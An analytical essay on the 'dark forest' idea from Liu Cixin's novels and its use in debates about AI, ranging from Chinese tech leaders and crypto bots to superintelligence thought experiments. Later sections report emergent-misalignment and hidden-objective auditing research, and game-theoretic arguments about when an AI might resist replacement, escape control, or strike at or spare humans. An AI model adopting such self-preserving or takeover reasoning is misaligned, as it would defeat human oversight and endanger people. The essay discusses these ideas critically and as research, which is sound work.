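The Three-Body Computing Constellation is a network of satellites that process data in orbit instead of sending all of it to the ground first. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads the project, and the first twelve satellites went up in May 2025. The name will remind Chinese readers of Liu's novels, but it would be a natural choice for a space project even without them, because physicists since Newton have studied the three-body problem of how three objects move under one another's gravity.

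Even when a company's name certainly comes from the novels, it is weak evidence that they influenced the company's thinking. Founders need a short, memorable name that investors and engineers will recognise, and a bestselling novel about intelligence and space is an obvious source. None of the three names implies that the company's owners expect a dark forest.

### Zhou Hongyi on a "new species"

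Zhou engaged more directly with Liu's ideas at the March 2026 forum, where Liu described handing power to AI as a road with no return. Zhou spoke mainly about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and used OpenClaw, which Chinese users call the "lobster", as his example. He said people should see these agents as a new species rather than as software.

He gave his reasons in the edited transcript. He thought a lobster already had roughly the ability of a graduate student, and that anyone with enough computing power could produce thousands of them. He imagined ten billion connected through the internet, developing abilities as a group that no single agent has. He considered this more realistic than one all-knowing machine. He said nobody will soon build the artificial Einstein or god that many people picture as superintelligence, and that building one might be a disaster.

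Zhou warned that people "may lose control of software" because of the way agents write programs. An agent that needs a tool first looks for one online. If it finds nothing suitable, it writes the tool itself and may use it only once before throwing it away. This adds to the code that Zhou already could not keep up with in his own programming. He expected AI to overturn the software industry within two years.

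As in Liu's scenario, the agents need not be hostile. The problem is the volume of code they write. It could be less serious where people can restrict what an agent installs or runs, because then they don't need to read every line. Zhou did not discuss such limits at the forum. His company sells security products, so it has an interest in people taking the risk seriously, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

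He also expected AI to divide people. Those who build and manage it would stay in charge, while those who only ask it for answers could end up under its control. He said experience had made him doubt his earlier hope that AI would turn everyone into a "super-individual", because few people argue with an AI for two days to reach a better answer and many are satisfied after two exchanges.

Zhou still pictured a friendly future. When Mi Lei asked the speakers to name the most science-fictional thing that could happen, Zhou described ten billion agents with their own identities, ways of communicating and society, which would eventually coexist peacefully with humans. He did not explain what would keep the peace between the two species. He also thought civilization might decline without AI, because physics has gone so long without a fundamental breakthrough and AI could help scientists make one.

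The ending is notably unlike Liu's work, even though Zhou is a fan of the trilogy and Zhou's company was once cast as an attacker in someone else's dark forest analogy. Zhou works in an industry that uses slang from the novels, but evidently thinks about AI in quite different terms, and never applies the dark forest or the chain of suspicion to it in the published discussion.

### Do the books shape AI research?

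In *The China Tech Canon*, Wang compares the place of Liu's trilogy in Chinese technology with that of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels in the United States. She says that terms such as "wallfacer", "chain of suspicion" and "technological explosion" are now common shorthand in boardrooms and policy circles. There are even essays on "Three-Body management science". But she writes that such books, while they affect how people imagine heroes, failure and the collapse of societies, "don't dictate policy or product".

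Her own examples suggest that founders who explain their thinking often credit other books. Lei was a student in 1987 when *Fire in the Valley*, a history of Silicon Valley, made him dream of building a world-class company. Wang Xing, who founded the delivery company Meituan, regularly cites the American investor Peter Thiel. The most relevant case is Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes large language models. He says his thinking about them was shaped by *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can go on solving problems without limit, a much more optimistic outlook than Liu's.

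The novels' influence on individual careers is easier to find. In Bloomberg's *China Uses Sci-Fi to Try to Spark a Tech Boom*, Hua Xia, a twenty-year-old student at Beihang University, says *The Three-Body Problem* led him to study aircraft design. Some AI researchers may well have chosen their field for similar reasons. But a novel can lead someone to a field without affecting the work they do there. Liu's essay gives an example from the space industry. China's aerospace agency asked him to consult, even though his novel portrays the country's space establishment as so conservative that an officer murders several of its members to make room for new ideas.

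Showing that the trilogy shapes AI research would require more specific evidence, such as a lab's leader explaining that the company kept a method secret or released a model early because it feared a rival's technological explosion. Even then, the novels might be only part of the reason, since companies had those motives long before Liu named them. Similarly, Alibaba named meeting rooms after places in Jin Yong's martial-arts novels, and its staff took nicknames from his characters. A visitor could learn something about the company's culture from these names, but very little about how its shopping sites work.

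## How did the dark forest enter Western debate about technology?

Western technologists first borrowed the dark forest to describe the internet and cryptocurrency. They extended it to AI in early 2023, and the best-known version was about a web full of machine-written text. A few writers have also used it to discuss AI as a threat to human survival, often in discussions of real aliens, but it is marginal in Western work on AI safety.

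### A famous first volume

*The Three-Body Problem* won the 2015 Hugo Award for Best Novel, one of science fiction's main prizes (The Hugo Awards, 2015). Global Voices (2015) reported that it was the first translated book, and the first by an Asian author, to win the award.

Mark Zuckerberg made *The Three-Body Problem* the twentieth pick of his 2015 book club and looked forward to "a fun break" from economics and social science, according to Business Insider's *Why Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to read this Chinese science fiction novel*. In a January 2017 interview transcribed by The American Presidency Project, Barack Obama counted the trilogy among the books he read to escape, praised its immense scope and joked that it made his problems with Congress seem petty. He didn't mention AI or the dark forest.

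The first volume won the Hugo and was Zuckerberg's choice, but Luo Ji works out the dark forest in the second. The first season of Netflix's adaptation, released in March 2024, also roughly covers the first novel, as Liptak (2026) notes in *Humanity is headed for extermination in the trailer for 3 Body Problem's second season*. Season two is due on 14 January 2027. When the series began, technologists had been using the dark forest image for almost five years.

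Its name helped the dark forest enter Western debate about technology. National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* credits Liu with giving an old idea a catchy label. People can use that label without adopting the argument behind it.

### Hiding from the public internet

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, published "The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet" in his personal newsletter on 19 May 2019. Metalabel, which has gathered eight works on the theme, traces the idea to Liu and the Fermi paradox.

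The designer Maggie Appleton (2023) summarises Strickler's essay in a talk on the same subject. She says he found public sites lifeless, because bots, marketers and clickbait had crowded out people writing sincerely, and dangerous, because anyone who did write sincerely might attract a mob. One of her examples is a woman who tweeted that she loved spending hours each morning in the garden, drinking coffee and talking with her husband, and got a stream of resentful replies.

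People therefore moved to newsletters and then to private group chats. Five days after Strickler's essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao called these refuges the "cozyweb". Appleton points out that search engines can't index private chats, so whatever people work out there is lost to everyone else.

This version keeps Liu's rule about hiding but drops his rule about striking first, since someone who retreats to a group chat attacks nobody. The predators and the prey are also mostly different parties, whereas each of Liu's civilizations is both. The chain of suspicion matters little here, because people know what spammers and mobs want.

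The stakes are lower too. Someone targeted by a mob can lose a job or a reputation, but that is far from extinction, and being visible may still be worth the risk. Appleton says writing openly online has brought her friends, collaborators and jobs.

A critical essay on the site wrecka.ge links the dark forest idea to people whose living depended on their online personas. It argues that paranoia and anxiety were widespread among them by the end of the 2010s. That may explain why the idea caught on with people who build and write about the internet, but it makes the idea a less reliable guide to everyone else's experience.

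Rao now thinks the picture no longer fits, because private groups that used to be hidden parts of one connected public are losing their connection to one another. By contrast, Liu's hunters still share one forest, where any of them might stumble on another. The idea still attracts writers. Bogna Konior has written a book about it, also called *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, which Gauntlett reviews in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet, and two other books*.

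### Bots that seize any visible profit

The cryptocurrency version is much closer to Liu's image of a forest where being discovered means sudden death. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared public record of payments and of small programs called smart contracts. A new transaction waits in the "mempool", where anyone can read it before it takes effect.

In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020) describe a failed attempt to rescue tokens worth about $12,000. A user of Uniswap, a trading service on Ethereum, had accidentally sent them to one of the service's contracts, where anyone who called a certain function could take them. The tokens had sat there unnoticed for about eight hours.

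Robinson wanted to recover them for their owner, but his transaction would have to pass through the mempool. Bots there look for any transaction that makes money, copy it, substitute their own address and try to get the copy processed first. They don't need to understand why a transaction makes money, because they can run it and see whether it does.

So the rescuers split the job into two transactions. The first would switch on a contract they had written, and the second would use that contract to collect the tokens. The second would fail if a bot tried it alone. Both had to go into the same block, the batch in which Ethereum processes transactions. But the service they used to submit transactions kept rejecting the second one, and in their hurry they let it go into a later block, where someone else took the tokens within seconds.

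Here detection does lead to almost certain loss. The money was safe while nobody noticed it, and the attempt to save it exposed it. Robinson and Konstantopoulos also keep the idea behind Luo Ji's broadcast, that revealing someone's position effectively destroys them.

The comparison with the bots describes predation well but not preemption, because it leaves out the motive in Liu's novel. His civilizations kill out of fear of what others may do or become, whereas the bots' owners want money. The owners' intentions are clear, there is no chain of suspicion, and a victim who loses $12,000 can't retaliate.

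People also designed Ethereum and can change it. Robinson and Konstantopoulos suggested sending a transaction directly to a miner, one of the operators who assembled the blocks at the time, so that it would skip the mempool. They expected miners to start exploiting users as the bots did, but hoped that new systems could prevent this, and named projects by Optimism and StarkWare. Their employer, Paradigm, disclosed that it had invested in both companies.

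According to *MEV and me*, a colleague's article for Paradigm, the essay helped to popularise "miner extractable value", the technical name for such profits. Six weeks after the essay appeared, trent (2020) replied that the openness that lets predators in also makes Ethereum a place for cooperation. Liu's hunters have no comparable way to agree on better rules.

### Proving that one is human

AI entered this line of thought just after the launch of ChatGPT. In January 2023, Appleton predicted in *The Dark Forest and Generative AI* that language models would fill the public web with dull but fluent text and drive more people into hiding. At the price she quotes in a later talk, about $0.002 per thousand words, a hundred thousand-word articles cost about 20 cents. (She says two cents, apparently by mistake.) She also imagines lobbyists running a thousand AI agents, each posing as an independent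 person with a website, a podcast and a book.

Appleton's version comes closer than Strickler's to Liu's problem of unreadable intentions. A reader who finds a new favourite blog can't tell whether a person wrote it, since a machine could write the same words. Humans therefore have to prove that they are not machines, which she calls a reverse Turing test.

A useful proof of being human has to be easy for a person and hard for a machine, much as a peaceful civilization needs a signal that a hostile one would not send. Appleton suggested original thinking, references to recent events and obscure friends, new slang, official certificates and meeting in person. Several of these are now less reliable. She wrote in her essay that language models could not consult outside sources, but by April 2023 she was describing software that let them search the web and run code. Meeting in person still works,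 though she admits that it is harder for people who are disabled, live somewhere remote or have little free time.

This use of the dark forest leaves out extinction, first strikes and technological explosions. The harm is that people waste time on junk and stop trusting one another. Appleton deliberately limits herself to relationships and information on the web, and says that how we might all end up unemployed or dead is "beyond my pay grade". She uses the dark forest to discuss AI, but doesn't make an argument about alignment.

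### What if the aliens are AIs?

A month after Appleton's essay, the economist Wim Naudé used much more of Liu's theory in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper for the IZA Institute of Labor Economics. Naudé (2023) argues that people who worry about AI have overlooked alien AI. Even if researchers solved alignment for the systems humans build, they would have no obvious way to align one built by aliens.

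He expects AI on Earth to begin improving itself, become superintelligent and eventually spread through the galaxy. If Earth is typical, the same should happen on other planets, some of which may have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced civilization humans meet is therefore likely to be an AI.

Naudé gives two reasons to fear extraterrestrial AI. One is the dark forest, including the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion. The other is that civilizations have reason to colonise the galaxy before their rivals do, if only in self-defence.

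He models the dark forest as a simple game. Earth either broadcasts or stays silent. An alien civilization that hears a broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike is a loss for Earth and a gain for the aliens, and every other outcome is worth zero to both. The aliens therefore strike, so Earth should have stayed silent. In a second game, Earth can strike if the aliens don't, and the aliens again do best to strike first.

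These conclusions follow almost directly from the payoffs. Contact has no benefits, and strikes always succeed at no loss to the attacker. If strikes can fail and provoke retaliation, the threshold in *Dark Forest Theory* applies, and the aliens should wait unless Earth is more likely to attack than their strike is to fail. Earth can't attack another star today, so the case for striking would depend on what Earth might become. A superintelligence whose strikes almost never failed might still find even a small risk from Earth too large. So Naudé could be right about the aliens he has in mind, but he hasn't shown that striking first is the best strategy for "any civilization". His game also leaves out third parties, which Dam shows can reverse the answer.

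Naudé himself raises a more basic doubt. Evolution shaped human fears, and he cites researchers who think that superintelligent AIs might not see one another as threats or resources. They might prefer to collaborate or keep apart. He calls the paper a thought experiment.

Naudé's practical advice is bolder, suggesting that accelerating AI development may be a wise precaution because humanity may need its own superintelligence to detect hostile aliens and defend itself. This is the weakest step in his argument. He cites Robin Hanson's estimate that humans should meet an expanding alien civilization in around 500 million years. If the meeting were equally likely to happen at any time in that period, the chance of it happening in a given decade would be one in fifty million. A ten-year delay that made human-built AI even slightly safer would be well worth that risk.

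Hanson's estimate is for civilizations that expand visibly, and a silent hunter could be much closer. Even so, hurrying makes sense only if the risk of an alien attack during the delay, which a human-built AI would have prevented, is larger than the risk that the delay removes. Naudé doesn't try to show this, so his argument supports building a well-aligned superintelligence at some point, but not building one soon.

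### Warning the neighbours

Miller and avturchin (2025) describe Earth as the source of the threat rather than its target in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. A misaligned superintelligence built here might spread fastest by radio, sending out instructions that would recreate it wherever someone followed them. Miller and avturchin want humanity to broadcast a warning first, telling listeners never to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they have verified who controls the planet.

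They hope this would also protect humans, because an AI that expected to gain less from conquering the galaxy would have slightly less reason to risk a takeover. The message could also ask aliens to treat an AI well only if it had treated its creators well.

They consider the dark forest objection and judge the fear "very likely misplaced". Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to harm us almost certainly knows about it already. And before anyone hostile could respond, Earth would probably have a superintelligence to defend it.

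Neither reply is fully convincing. Signs of life don't show that a planet has technology, and a hunter might ignore a planet with only microbes or animals. The proposed message would announce that Earth was about to go through a technological explosion, which is what Luo Ji thinks others fear. The second reply assumes that the superintelligence would defend humans, but the reason for sending the message is that it might not.

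The benefits look small as well. Miller and avturchin suggest aiming the warning at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. It would arrive before any signal an AI sent later, since both would travel at the speed of light. But it would deter an AI only if the AI took seriously the possibility that somebody there would listen and obey. Miller and avturchin accept that the proposal would seem strange to most people and could damage the credibility of the AI safety movement.

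In the proposed "reverse dark forest", civilizations would stay mostly silent, as they do in Liu's version. Their silence would serve to protect them by keeping misaligned AIs uncertain about who else was out there, rather than come from fear of one another.

Another argument on LessWrong is that the possibility of hostile aliens gives humans and AI a reason to stay allies. Biological and artificial minds might have different strengths in a war, and after a long time living together without violence, they would have a trust that neither could quickly build with a newcomer. An AI that cared about its own survival might therefore keep humans around. On this view, people also have to weigh the danger of misaligned AI against the danger of falling behind in defensive technology. But the argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about surviving. It also rests on the strong assumption that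 humans would remain more useful than whatever a superintelligence could design to replace them.

### A marginal image in AI safety

The dark forest is not a central idea in Western AI safety writing. The field's main concepts were in place before Liu's *The Dark Forest* came out in English in 2015. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the field's best-known books, was published in 2014.

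The two literatures have stayed largely separate since then. Naudé's paper combines them, but he takes his account of AI risk from writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and his strike-first argument from others who study encounters between civilizations. He complains that Toby Ord dismisses alien AI in a single paragraph of *The Precipice*, a long survey of threats to humanity's survival. The academic papers that analyse the dark forest in detail, including Dam's, belong mostly to game theory and the search for extraterrestrial life.

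The separation makes sense because many arguments about misalignment don't depend on mutual fear. An AI with the wrong goals might harm people because they were in its way, even if it understood them perfectly and felt no threat from them. The dark forest is more relevant to narrower questions about conflict. Forum writers have applied it to fighting between AI systems, and commentators have applied it to the rivalry between the United States and China.

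When the dark forest appears in Western arguments about AI and survival, it is mostly in forum posts, commentary and the occasional speculative paper. LessWrong users have discussed the trilogy at length, but often as fiction or as a study of how competition traps everyone. Some leading authors have surely read the novels, and it is hard to prove that they never use the image.

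## Is an AI like an alien civilization?

An AI far more capable than people would resemble an alien civilization in one important way. People might be unable to tell what its aims were. But AI systems learn from human writing, and people build them and can examine them. These differences weaken the chain of suspicion, though they don't guarantee that an AI would share human aims, or that people would be safe with one that did.

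### Liu's interpreter and his ant

Liu compared AI to aliens in October 2026, while answering a question about real aliens in the Chinese interview by 陈. He said that whether humans should make contact with another civilization depends on how advanced it is. Visitors who could cross hundreds or thousands of light-years would differ so much from humans in technology and biology that people might not recognise them as intelligent, let alone talk to them. He said AI was not yet more intelligent than humans, but that after a singularity people might use it to communicate with aliens.

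He then saw a problem with this interpreter. He said that AI is a philosophical "other", as aliens are in the universe, and that a singularity that left humans behind would make AI an "alien" too. On this view, a mind is alien if it differs enough from human minds, even if it originated on Earth.

English readers could easily miss the remark. The English edition of People's Daily reports Liu's affection for AI but leaves out the passage about the "other", though Chen paraphrases it for Global Times.

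纪源资本 summarises an example Liu gave in his later interview with Shi Pin Dao. An ant on a table can't judge how intelligent a human is because the gap is too wide, and people would have the same trouble with a vastly superior alien or AI. Liu had written about ants long before. *The Dark Forest* opens with one climbing the gravestone where Ye Wenjie gives Luo Ji her axioms, and it understands nothing of the conversation.

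The ant example shows less about ability than about aims. People, unlike ants, have a concept of intelligence and ways to test for it. A weak chess player who can't follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still count the grandmaster's wins. Similarly, people can often check a proof or test a machine that they could never have produced.

An AI's aims are harder to judge from its results, because an AI that wants to help people and one that is waiting for a better moment to act against them may behave identically for years. The commentary raises the related question of whether people should trust an AI that gives a correct answer but can't explain it in terms they follow, and whether they could still supervise it.

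### An email from the aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses aliens to make a point about preparation. He imagines that a superior alien civilization emails humanity to say it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replies with an automatic out-of-office message.

An earlier version appeared in a 2014 article in The Independent by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In that version, humans tell the aliens to call when they get here. The four thought this was more or less how the world was treating AI.

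Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, discusses Hawking's warnings about aliens and AI together. In 2010 Hawking said that a more advanced civilization would probably destroy humanity, judging by how humans have behaved. In 2014 he said that full AI could mean the end of the human race. Livio remarks that someone who took both warnings seriously might conclude that people should neither search for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines.

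The aliens in Russell's email need only be much more capable than humans and on their way. They don't have to be hostile or impossible to understand, so the email is a good argument for preparing early, even if nobody knows what to expect. Humanity does much better in Liu's novels, where the Trisolarans are four centuries away and people start on their defences at once.

The email is less useful as a guide to how to prepare, because people can delay an AI and influence its aims but could do neither with an alien fleet. Russell's work depends on this difference. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he thinks the biggest challenge is how people have been thinking about intelligent machines, and he has said since the 1990s that a fairly simple change of approach would reduce the risk. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to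 accept correction.

The same difference may explain some of the complacency. AI arrives as a series of products, each useful enough to make people want the next, whereas a fleet is useless to them before it lands.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, takes the comparison further by asking people to picture a whole civilization inside the computers, thinking millions of times faster than humans do. At a million times human speed, a person who took thirty seconds to answer a question would keep it waiting for what felt like almost a year. In the dark forest, the distance between stars delays communication, and here the difference in thinking speed could do the same. But the delay would be very one-sided, because humans would get their replies at once and have far too little time to think about them.

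### A mind that learned from us

Zhang Xiaoyu, a Chinese writer on technology and civilization, rejects the premise of the comparison. In a text that the Tencent Research Institute, the internet company's think tank, published in August 2025, he argues that the chain of suspicion arises between strangers. Humans and aliens share no history, so neither has any basis for working out what the other means or wants. AI has absorbed human history because it is formed from human writing, so he concludes that the chain of suspicion does not apply to it.

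Part of this is clearly right. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubted that civilizations could learn each other's languages from signals alone, but a language model is trained on an enormous record of how people use words. It can discuss promises, fear and mercy with people in terms they recognise, and ask what they meant.

The shared history mostly helps AIs understand people, though, rather than the other way around. An AI trained on human writing has a great deal of evidence about how people think, while people have no comparable library written by AIs about themselves. If the AI is hostile, its knowledge of people makes it more dangerous. The wolf in Mike Evans's story could get into the house only because it knew how a grandmother looks and talks.

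Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, starts from much the same premise as Zhang but is far more worried. In an August 2026 essay for the magazine *Qunzhong*, he calls AI a mirror of human intelligence, though he says it may think further and more thoroughly than people do. Human relations still include control, deception, plunder, hatred and war, and Tang expects these to show up in how AI thinks. He says that until people treat one another more humanely, their relations with AI will be complicated and dangerous.

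Tang also sees that the mirror could be incomplete. If human thought depends on having a body, or on some part of the mind that reason has never recognised, an AI may not get it from text. He leaves the question open. People rarely write down what everyone takes for granted, so an AI could know our literature very well and still lack something that keeps most of us from harming each other.

### Does human writing produce human aims?

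Zhang's objection would be much stronger if training on human text reliably gave an AI decent human aims. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how easily a model's apparent aims can change after that training. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, and trained it further on 6,000 short programming exercises. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole.

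The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The same code had no such effect when the users in the exercises said they wanted it for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something more general from giving insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

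Researchers at OpenAI later traced much of this behaviour to a pattern of activity inside the model. In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. This is awkward for both sides of the argument, because the hostile model was unsafe even though it was not especially alien. It seems to have drawn on villains that humans had written.

A chatbot's statements about enslaving humanity are poor evidence of what it would do with real power, and most developers try to train models in the opposite direction. But the experiment does show that human text contains material for many different characters. Later training strongly influences which of them a model adopts, and it can have effects that nobody intended.

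This leaves Zhang with a narrower claim than the one he makes. Humans and AI need not be totally ignorant of each other, the way Liu's civilizations are. They can still have good reason to doubt each other, as humans do, and whether such doubts could lead to a first strike depends on much more than where the AI learned language.

### Could an AI prove that it hides nothing?

Zhang discussed this with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A conversation is an odd way to settle the question, because a deceptive model could have given the same replies. An AI's assurance has the same weakness as a friendly greeting in the dark forest. Even a frank admission that no proof is possible might be an effective way to win trust.

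It is difficult to prove that something is absent. An AI could show its instructions, its written reasoning and a long record of good behaviour, and a suspicious person could still wonder whether it was hiding something. Humans can't prove that they hide nothing either, but they still trust one another, partly because they know roughly what people are like and because one person can do only so much damage. Neither reason would apply fully to a superintelligence.

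*The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*, a chapter in the collection *Machine Decision is Not Final*, suggests that the problem may grow as an AI becomes more capable. It considers the idea that human intelligence lies in the gap between what we think and what we communicate. In one of its epigraphs, the science fiction writer Peter Watts points out that honeybees don't deliberately hide what they are saying, and that it would be intelligent if they did. By this measure, the Trisolarans, who show their thoughts to everyone nearby, lack an ability that even a human child has. An AI that became more intelligent in this sense would become better at concealment.

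People have an advantage over Liu's hunters here, because they do not have to rely on what the AI tells them. They can copy it, test the copies in thousands of invented situations and examine its internal calculations. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such access helps. They trained a model to have a hidden aim of pleasing the automated systems that rated its answers, even where their ratings were flawed. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study its internals and training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

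The fourth team was in roughly the position of someone exchanging signals with an alien. The other three had kinds of evidence that no civilization in the novels has about a distant neighbour. The result supports Zhang's view that AI is a different case, though for a different reason, which is that inspecting the AI helped more than talking to it.

Still, the teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers had planted an aim simple enough to describe in a sentence. Finding one hidden aim also doesn't rule out others. Inspection can make concealment less likely, which may be enough to decide whether to use a system, but it doesn't provide the proof that Zhang and Claude were discussing.

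### The civilization contract

If people can't verify what a superintelligence wants, they might look for a reason it would spare them regardless of its goals. Zhang proposes one, which he calls a civilization contract. In his argument, the first superintelligence is version 1.0 and its more capable successor is version 2.0.

1. Version 1.0 is strong enough to destroy humanity.
2. It knows that technological explosions happen. One day a version 2.0 may be as far ahead of it as it is ahead of humans.
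3. Version 2.0 will then have to decide what to do with version 1.0, and can look at how version 1.0 treated the weaker minds that came before it.
4. If version 1.0 wiped out its makers, it has given version 2.0 a precedent for wiping out version 1.0.
5. Version 1.0 therefore spares humans, for its own sake. Version 2.0 has the same reason to spare version 1.0, because it may face a version 3.0.

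In Liu's dark forest, the strong have a reason to kill the weak because a technological explosion could let the weak catch up. Zhang argues that the same uncertainty is a reason for mercy, since the strong may soon be weak themselves. This argument doesn't require a formal agreement, or that the first version of an AI love people.

The proposal also deals with a difficulty in older contract theories. Hobbes thought people have reason to accept a common ruler partly because they are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Humans could hardly threaten a superintelligence that way, but in Zhang's contract they don't need to, because version 2.0 poses the threat.

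Chinese policy researchers have also written about contracts with superintelligence. Two institutes at Fudan University released a report on the subject at the Shanghai Forum in April 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026). A related English report by the center has a chapter that goes from "Hobbesian order" to the smart contracts used on blockchains. A smart contract can move money without anyone's consent once its conditions are met. Holding a superintelligence to a contract is harder, since it might be able to rewrite or ignore the program.

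### Would version 1.0 keep to it?

Whether the contract is worth keeping depends on a few quantities. Let p be the chance that a stronger successor appears which version 1.0 can't control. Let d be the amount by which sparing humans lowers the chance that this successor destroys version 1.0. Let L be what version 1.0 loses if that happens, and c what it costs to spare humans. Version 1.0 should keep to the contract if

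p × d × L > c.

Suppose that p is 50 per cent and d is 2 percentage points. Sparing humans is then worthwhile if the resulting loss is less than 1 per cent of what version 1.0 would lose by being destroyed. This condition seems easy to meet, because humans need only one planet. Alexey Turchin, the "avturchin" who wanted to warn the neighbours about dangerous AI, has made a similar point in a message to a future AI. According to proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), he argues that dismantling human bodies would yield very few useful atoms, so people are worth more alive.

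But free humans could also build a rival superintelligence. If leaving them free adds 2 percentage points to the chance that something destroys version 1.0, then c is at least 2 per cent of L, and the contract is no longer worthwhile for version 1.0. Version 1.0 could avoid this risk by keeping people alive but powerless. Zhang's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that humans would survive than that they would stay free, unless version 2.0 would also treat its predecessor worse for keeping them captive.

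The largest assumption implicit in the value of d is that version 2.0 cares about precedent. The contract works only if version 2.0's treatment of version 1.0 depends on what happened to humans. If version 2.0 spares every predecessor out of kindness, version 1.0 can kill humans and still be safe. If version 2.0 removes every predecessor because they are in the way, version 1.0 gains nothing by behaving well.

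Version 2.0 might spare version 1.0 if it expects version 3.0 to follow the same rule. Pension systems can work this way, with each generation supporting retirees because it expects the next to do the same. But a chain in which every version destroys the one before is just as consistent, since no version could save itself by being the first to show mercy.

The chain also mustn't have a known end. If everyone knew that version 5.0 would be the last, because physics allowed nothing better, version 5.0 would have no one to fear and could do what it liked with version 4.0. Version 4.0 would foresee this and have no reason to spare version 3.0, and so on back to humans. The contract therefore works only if every version thinks that something stronger may still come.

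The contract faces a further difficulty if version 1.0 designs version 2.0 itself. If it can choose its successor's aims, it can make version 2.0 loyal and stop worrying about how it will be judged. If it can't, it has an alignment problem of its own and may prefer not to build version 2.0 at all. It would then have to fear only successors built by others, which gives it another reason to keep humans under control. The contract binds version 1.0 only if it can neither make version 2.0 loyal nor prevent its creation, yet is confident that version 2.0 will care about precedent. These conditions could all hold, but only in a narrow range of cases.

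An AI that cares about some goal in the world, rather than about its own existence, might accept being replaced by a newer version that pursued the same goal.

*Epistle to the Successor*, a 2025 open letter that also gives a future AI reasons to spare people, acknowledges that its writers can't predict what the AI will value, which other powerful agents will exist, or how the AI will view decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Its view of decision theory could matter a lot for Zhang's contract. If version 1.0 expects version 2.0 to reason much as it does, it may treat its own mercy as a sign that version 2.0 will be merciful too. A version that counts only the effects of its actions would give that sign no weight.

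One of Turchin's reasons for an AI to keep humans alive is that it will eventually explore space and meet other civilizations. If they judged newcomers by how they had treated their makers, sparing humans would be a sensible precaution. The AI could not design these judges to be loyal, as it could its own successors, but the argument relies on other civilizations existing and caring how it treated humans. In a dark forest, they would attack a merciful AI as readily as a cruel one.

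So the contract gives some possible superintelligences a reason to spare humans, but people can't use it to determine whether they are building one of those. Its main attraction is that it might still work if alignment had partly failed. Relying on it instead of alignment would be a mistake, because how people build and train version 1.0 determines whether it values its survival, fears its successors and cares about precedent.

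### Ruin by gift

Zhang also reverses the idea of the technological explosion. In his version, a stronger mind can ruin a weaker one by giving it technology it can't govern. The weaker side gets the explosion without the time it might have used to learn to live with the results.

In the dark forest, a civilization could destroy another by giving it dangerous technology and letting it do the damage to itself. A distant observer would have trouble distinguishing this from a species that invented too much too soon on its own. An honest and obliging AI could cause the same harm without being hostile, by fulfilling every request for a stronger pathogen, a cheaper weapon or a way to run a government without needing its citizens.

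This is a problem for Zhang's reassurance about the chain of suspicion. Even if people understood an AI perfectly and it hid nothing from them, its help might still destroy them. It is also unclear how the contract would treat such a case. Version 1.0 could say that it had spared humans and given them everything they asked for, and version 2.0 would have to decide whether that counted as mercy.

An AI could avoid the danger by releasing its discoveries slowly or withholding some of them. Somebody would then have to decide what humanity was ready for. If the AI decided, people would lose control of their own development for the sake of keeping control of their technology. If people decided, they would need to judge inventions they did not yet understand and stop rivals from asking for them first.

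## Could humans and AI systems be driven to strike first?

People and today's AI systems are not in a dark forest. They can talk instantly, people can inspect the systems and switch them off, and no current model would be likely to win a war. The risk comes from a future system that can resist a shutdown, is quickly gaining power, and has aims people still cannot check. Bargaining theory, which political scientists use to explain ordinary wars, describes that case better than Liu's argument does.

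### The five conditions between people and machines

Slow communication is the condition that most clearly fails, since people exchange messages with AI systems all day. There is also an enforcer, since courts can punish people and companies that misuse AI, and a legislature could forbid them to mistreat it. But a court can't fine or imprison a model that owns nothing and may have copies elsewhere, so the law reaches AI systems only through the people who run them. If a system escaped their control, anyone who wanted to punish it would first have to overpower it.

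People and AI systems have unequal reasons to strike first. In Ou's model, a side should strike when it thinks an attack on itself is more likely than the failure of its own strike. The model gives both sides the same success rate, but the rule still works if their rates differ. For people, a strike can mean shutting the system down. If that works 99 per cent of the time and they lose little by it, they have reason to do it whenever they put the chance of an attack above 1 per cent. A system whose own attack would work 5 per cent of the time should wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that people will shut it down.

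An AI system might be sure that humans will act against it, because developers routinely retrain their models and replace them with newer ones. To a system that wanted to keep pursuing its present goals, replacement would be an attack it knew about in advance, without having to infer it through a chain of suspicion. The system could then have a reason to resist even if it would probably fail, unless people offered it something better or had trained it to accept being replaced.

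AI may also meet the condition about sudden leaps in power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic set for automated research.

That leaves unreadable intentions, where the evidence is more mixed.

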